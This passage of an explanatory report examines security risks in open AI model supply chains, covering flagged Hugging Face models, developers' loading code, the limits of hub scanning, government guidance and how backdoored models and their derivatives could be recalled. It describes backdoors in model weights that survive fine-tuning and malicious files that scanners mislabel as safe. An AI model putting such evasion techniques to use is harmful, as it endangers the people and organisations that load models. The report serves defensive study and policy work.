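| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| GitHub projects that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Demonstration pages on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 pages |

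The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. Excluding test models, the most mentioned was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, which had over 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub projects and on 82 demonstration pages, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. It is flagged because its pickle file could run code.

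Nguyen and colleagues then studied how developers load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. They used a program to trace each model's name through the code and collect the most common patterns. Developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only after checking something practical, such as whether a copy was already on the computer. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

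Developers may be checking in ways the program missed. It looked for common patterns, so it could miss a rare check. An exact revision is a text value, and the program discarded most of those before searching, so it probably missed developers who had pinned one. A company that approves models on an internal mirror does its checking outside the code.

The team also counted 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported weakness. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard against harmful code in the file. In another 261, the developer had either switched a safeguard off or left it at its default setting. Some of these are probably safe, because PyTorch and Transformers now have safer defaults. The 48 places where developers had explicitly enabled `trust_remote_code` are clearer evidence of risk.

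A flagged file may also be harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog found a harmless test file marked "Unsafe" even though its name indicated that any detection would be a false positive.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program ever ran. They also searched only public code and missed names that a program assembles while running. Their figures therefore can't measure how many people a malicious model has harmed, and could understate how widely people use the flagged models.

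### What hubs check and what they leave to users

Hugging Face scans every file when somebody changes a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, users see a warning if a file is unsafe, and the company advises the owner, who may be the attacker, to remove it. Hugging Face has also disabled malicious repositories itself, usually within a day or two of a report in the cases described earlier. For some skills, ClawHub automatically blocks the download rather than only warning users.

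Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists features that protect publishers' accounts, such as two-factor authentication and signed changes. Organisations can also have a verified badge. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that the badge confirms the organisation's identity but doesn't mean anyone has audited its models.

Users still have to decide what to load. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* suggests choosing models from people and organisations they trust, or relying on signed changes. In 2024, Protect AI quoted the hub's documentation as saying that pickle scanning was not foolproof and that checking a file was "your responsibility as a user".

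Most other hubs document fewer checks than Hugging Face. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared Hugging Face with Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face. PyTorch Hub can download and run Python code from any public GitHub project. A smaller collection can rely on human review instead of scanning, as OpenMMLab does for the models it offers.

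### Safeguards that depend on the user

Digregorio and colleagues also examined five frameworks for building models. They concluded that most of the frameworks and hubs only partly address the risks, often by shifting responsibility to users. PyTorch's weights-only loading, for example, protects users while they load the weights, but users must get the code that defines the model separately and decide whether to trust it. Skops, a library for sharing models built with the scikit-learn framework, lists unfamiliar components for the user to approve.

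Such a review helps only if the list is accurate. In one of six flaws the team found in Skops and Keras, the list showed the user a harmless component while the file used another field to reach a dangerous function. Keras also silently ignored its "safe mode" setting when it loaded models in an older format. Google's security team initially declined to treat that as a flaw to fix, saying that users should not rely on safe mode for that level of protection, but the Keras developers fixed it anyway. All six flaws now have fixes, though many people still download old versions of Keras.

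With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an example of each attack several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the other. The two "Safe" files were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face itself had introduced but none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site displayed these results as "Safe". Hugging Face may have improved its scanning since the test, but a label that distinguished "checked" from "could not check" would have avoided the mistake even without a better scanner.

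Labels also affect what people worry about. The team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents rated their comfort with loading a Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number concerned about harmful code fell from 44 to 8. Separately, 39 said they would feel more comfortable using a hub with built-in scanners. The survey was small and spread through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers may not apply to developers generally.

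### What governments ask

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies address organisations that develop or deploy AI, so the insurer is responsible for much of the checking. They advise it to:

- choose reputable sources but still treat everything from the web as untrusted
- prefer file formats that can't carry code, and check hashes and signatures
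- keep a registry of the exact model versions it has tested and approved
- require suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents, and write security duties into contracts
- prepare a plan for incidents in its AI supply chain.

An organisation can hold a software company to a contract, but not an anonymous account holder on a hub. The agencies also suggest pruning or fine-tuning to disrupt malicious changes to a model, though experiments have shown that backdoors can survive both.

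The guidance warns that agents may need separate advice. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes a guide that agencies from five countries published on 1 May 2026. The guide is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, particularly in critical infrastructure.

Governments have also promoted bills of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what such a list should contain. For the claims model, it would include a hash of the weights, the model it was fine-tuned from, the software it depends on, and the companies that trained or fine-tuned it. The list's author would sign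 it. Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that these entries supplement the ordinary list for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

The G7 recommendations are voluntary, but EU law imposes some binding duties. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to check components they take from others, including free software, and to keep a bill of materials. A company that sells claims software containing a downloaded model would probably have to check the model. An insurer that uses a model only internally has no such duty under this law, because it is not selling a product.

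The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. It waives these duties for most models released under a free licence with public weights, but not for those it classes as posing systemic risk. Makers of high-risk AI systems will have to guard against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components.

| Document | Who should act | From | Binding | What it covers |
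| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | October 2025 | No | Open models, data and software, with other advice for agents |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list | AI developers and deployers | May 2026 | No | Models, software tools and the data that passes between components |
| Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024 | Makers of digital products supplied commercially in the EU | September 2026 for reporting exploited flaws, December 2027 for most duties | Yes | Commercial plugins, but not free software outside commercial activity |
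| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of those models | August 2025 | Yes | Open models, with fewer duties for most of them |

Neither EU law was written with skills or agent configuration files in mind. A company that sells a plugin may have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a hobbyist who gives away a skill with the same fault probably has none.

### Hubs, publishers or recipients?

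Hubs can check a file once for everyone who downloads it. They also control accounts and can remove a repository without the publisher's agreement. But they can't examine everything closely. Hugging Face held about 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues wrote. Spending just ten minutes on each would take 350,000 hours, or about 200 people working for a year. Hubs must therefore rely on automatic scanners, which make errors. A law that made a hub liable for every harmful file might lead it to accept models only from large companies.

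Publishers know the most about how they made a model. They can save the weights as safetensors, sign the files and record the base model while the details are still available. A dishonest publisher will skip these steps or lie, so records from honest publishers help mainly by making it easier to refuse models without them.

How much work such records take depends on who has to produce them. A large laboratory can build them into its training software. A volunteer who quantises other people's models may not know what data went into them, and could stop publishing if the paperwork takes longer than the conversion. Small laboratories would face a similar problem with every adapter they release. Hubs could reduce the work by calculating hashes and filling in the file list automatically. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also lets someone other than the producer write the list, so a company that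 depends on a volunteer's model could do it.

Only recipients know what a model will have access to. An insurer, for example, decides whether its agent can pay claims or only draft letters, and the same backdoor is much more dangerous in an agent that pays claims. The insurer is also harmed if that decision goes wrong. But if every recipient has to investigate every model, thousands of them will repeat the same work, and many lack the skills to do it.

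Developers of loading software could relieve all three. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs built on many frameworks rely on the same few download functions. They recommend adding warnings or approval steps to these functions, so that developers see a flag when they use them. Safer default settings work in a similar way and require no work from volunteers, though developers can turn them off.

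The best division of work probably combines these approaches. Loading software can refuse hidden code by default, hubs can scan uploads and remove harmful ones, and commercial publishers can supply signed records. The insurer would still have to test the model for its own purpose and limit the model's permissions, because nobody else can do either.

### Recalling copies and derivatives

A hub that disables a repository can't remove copies elsewhere, such as the poisoned model that remained on Ollama.

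Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall an unsafe product, and under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to do the same with a general-purpose model. The provider can stop distributing the model and warn its customers, but it can't delete copies of an open model that others have downloaded, and may not know who has them.

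Tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot partly solve this problem for ordinary software by comparing a project's components with public lists of known flaws and alerting its developers. Nguyen and colleagues say that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or aren't mature. They propose publishing machine-readable warnings about models, which software could pass on to fine-tuned versions, packages and applications.

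A list of hashes finds only exact copies, so finding derivatives requires a record of which model came from which. Nguyen and colleagues used the base-model labels that publishers add on Hugging Face, but only 22.2% of the flagged models had one. Some of the others may be original models, but some publishers probably left the label out, so the count of 419 derivatives is probably too low.

Whether a derivative is dangerous depends on the original fault. Harmful code in a pickle file runs on the fine-tuner's computer when they load the file, but saving the fine-tuned weights normally creates a new file without that code. This may partly explain why only 43 of the 419 derivatives had flags of their own, although many had also not been scanned, including most of the 24 models fine-tuned from the popular text classifier. A backdoor in the weights can pass into a derivative without causing any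 flag, so a clean scan is no reason to leave that derivative out of a recall.

Somebody also has to act on the warning. The publisher of a fine-tuned model may have abandoned it, and a company that receives only the finished application may not know which model is inside. If the insurer keeps a registry of its models and what each was made from, it can at least find its copies of the affected model. If it has fine-tuned a backdoored model on its claims data, it must delete the download, withdraw the fine-tuned version and train a replacement from a different base.
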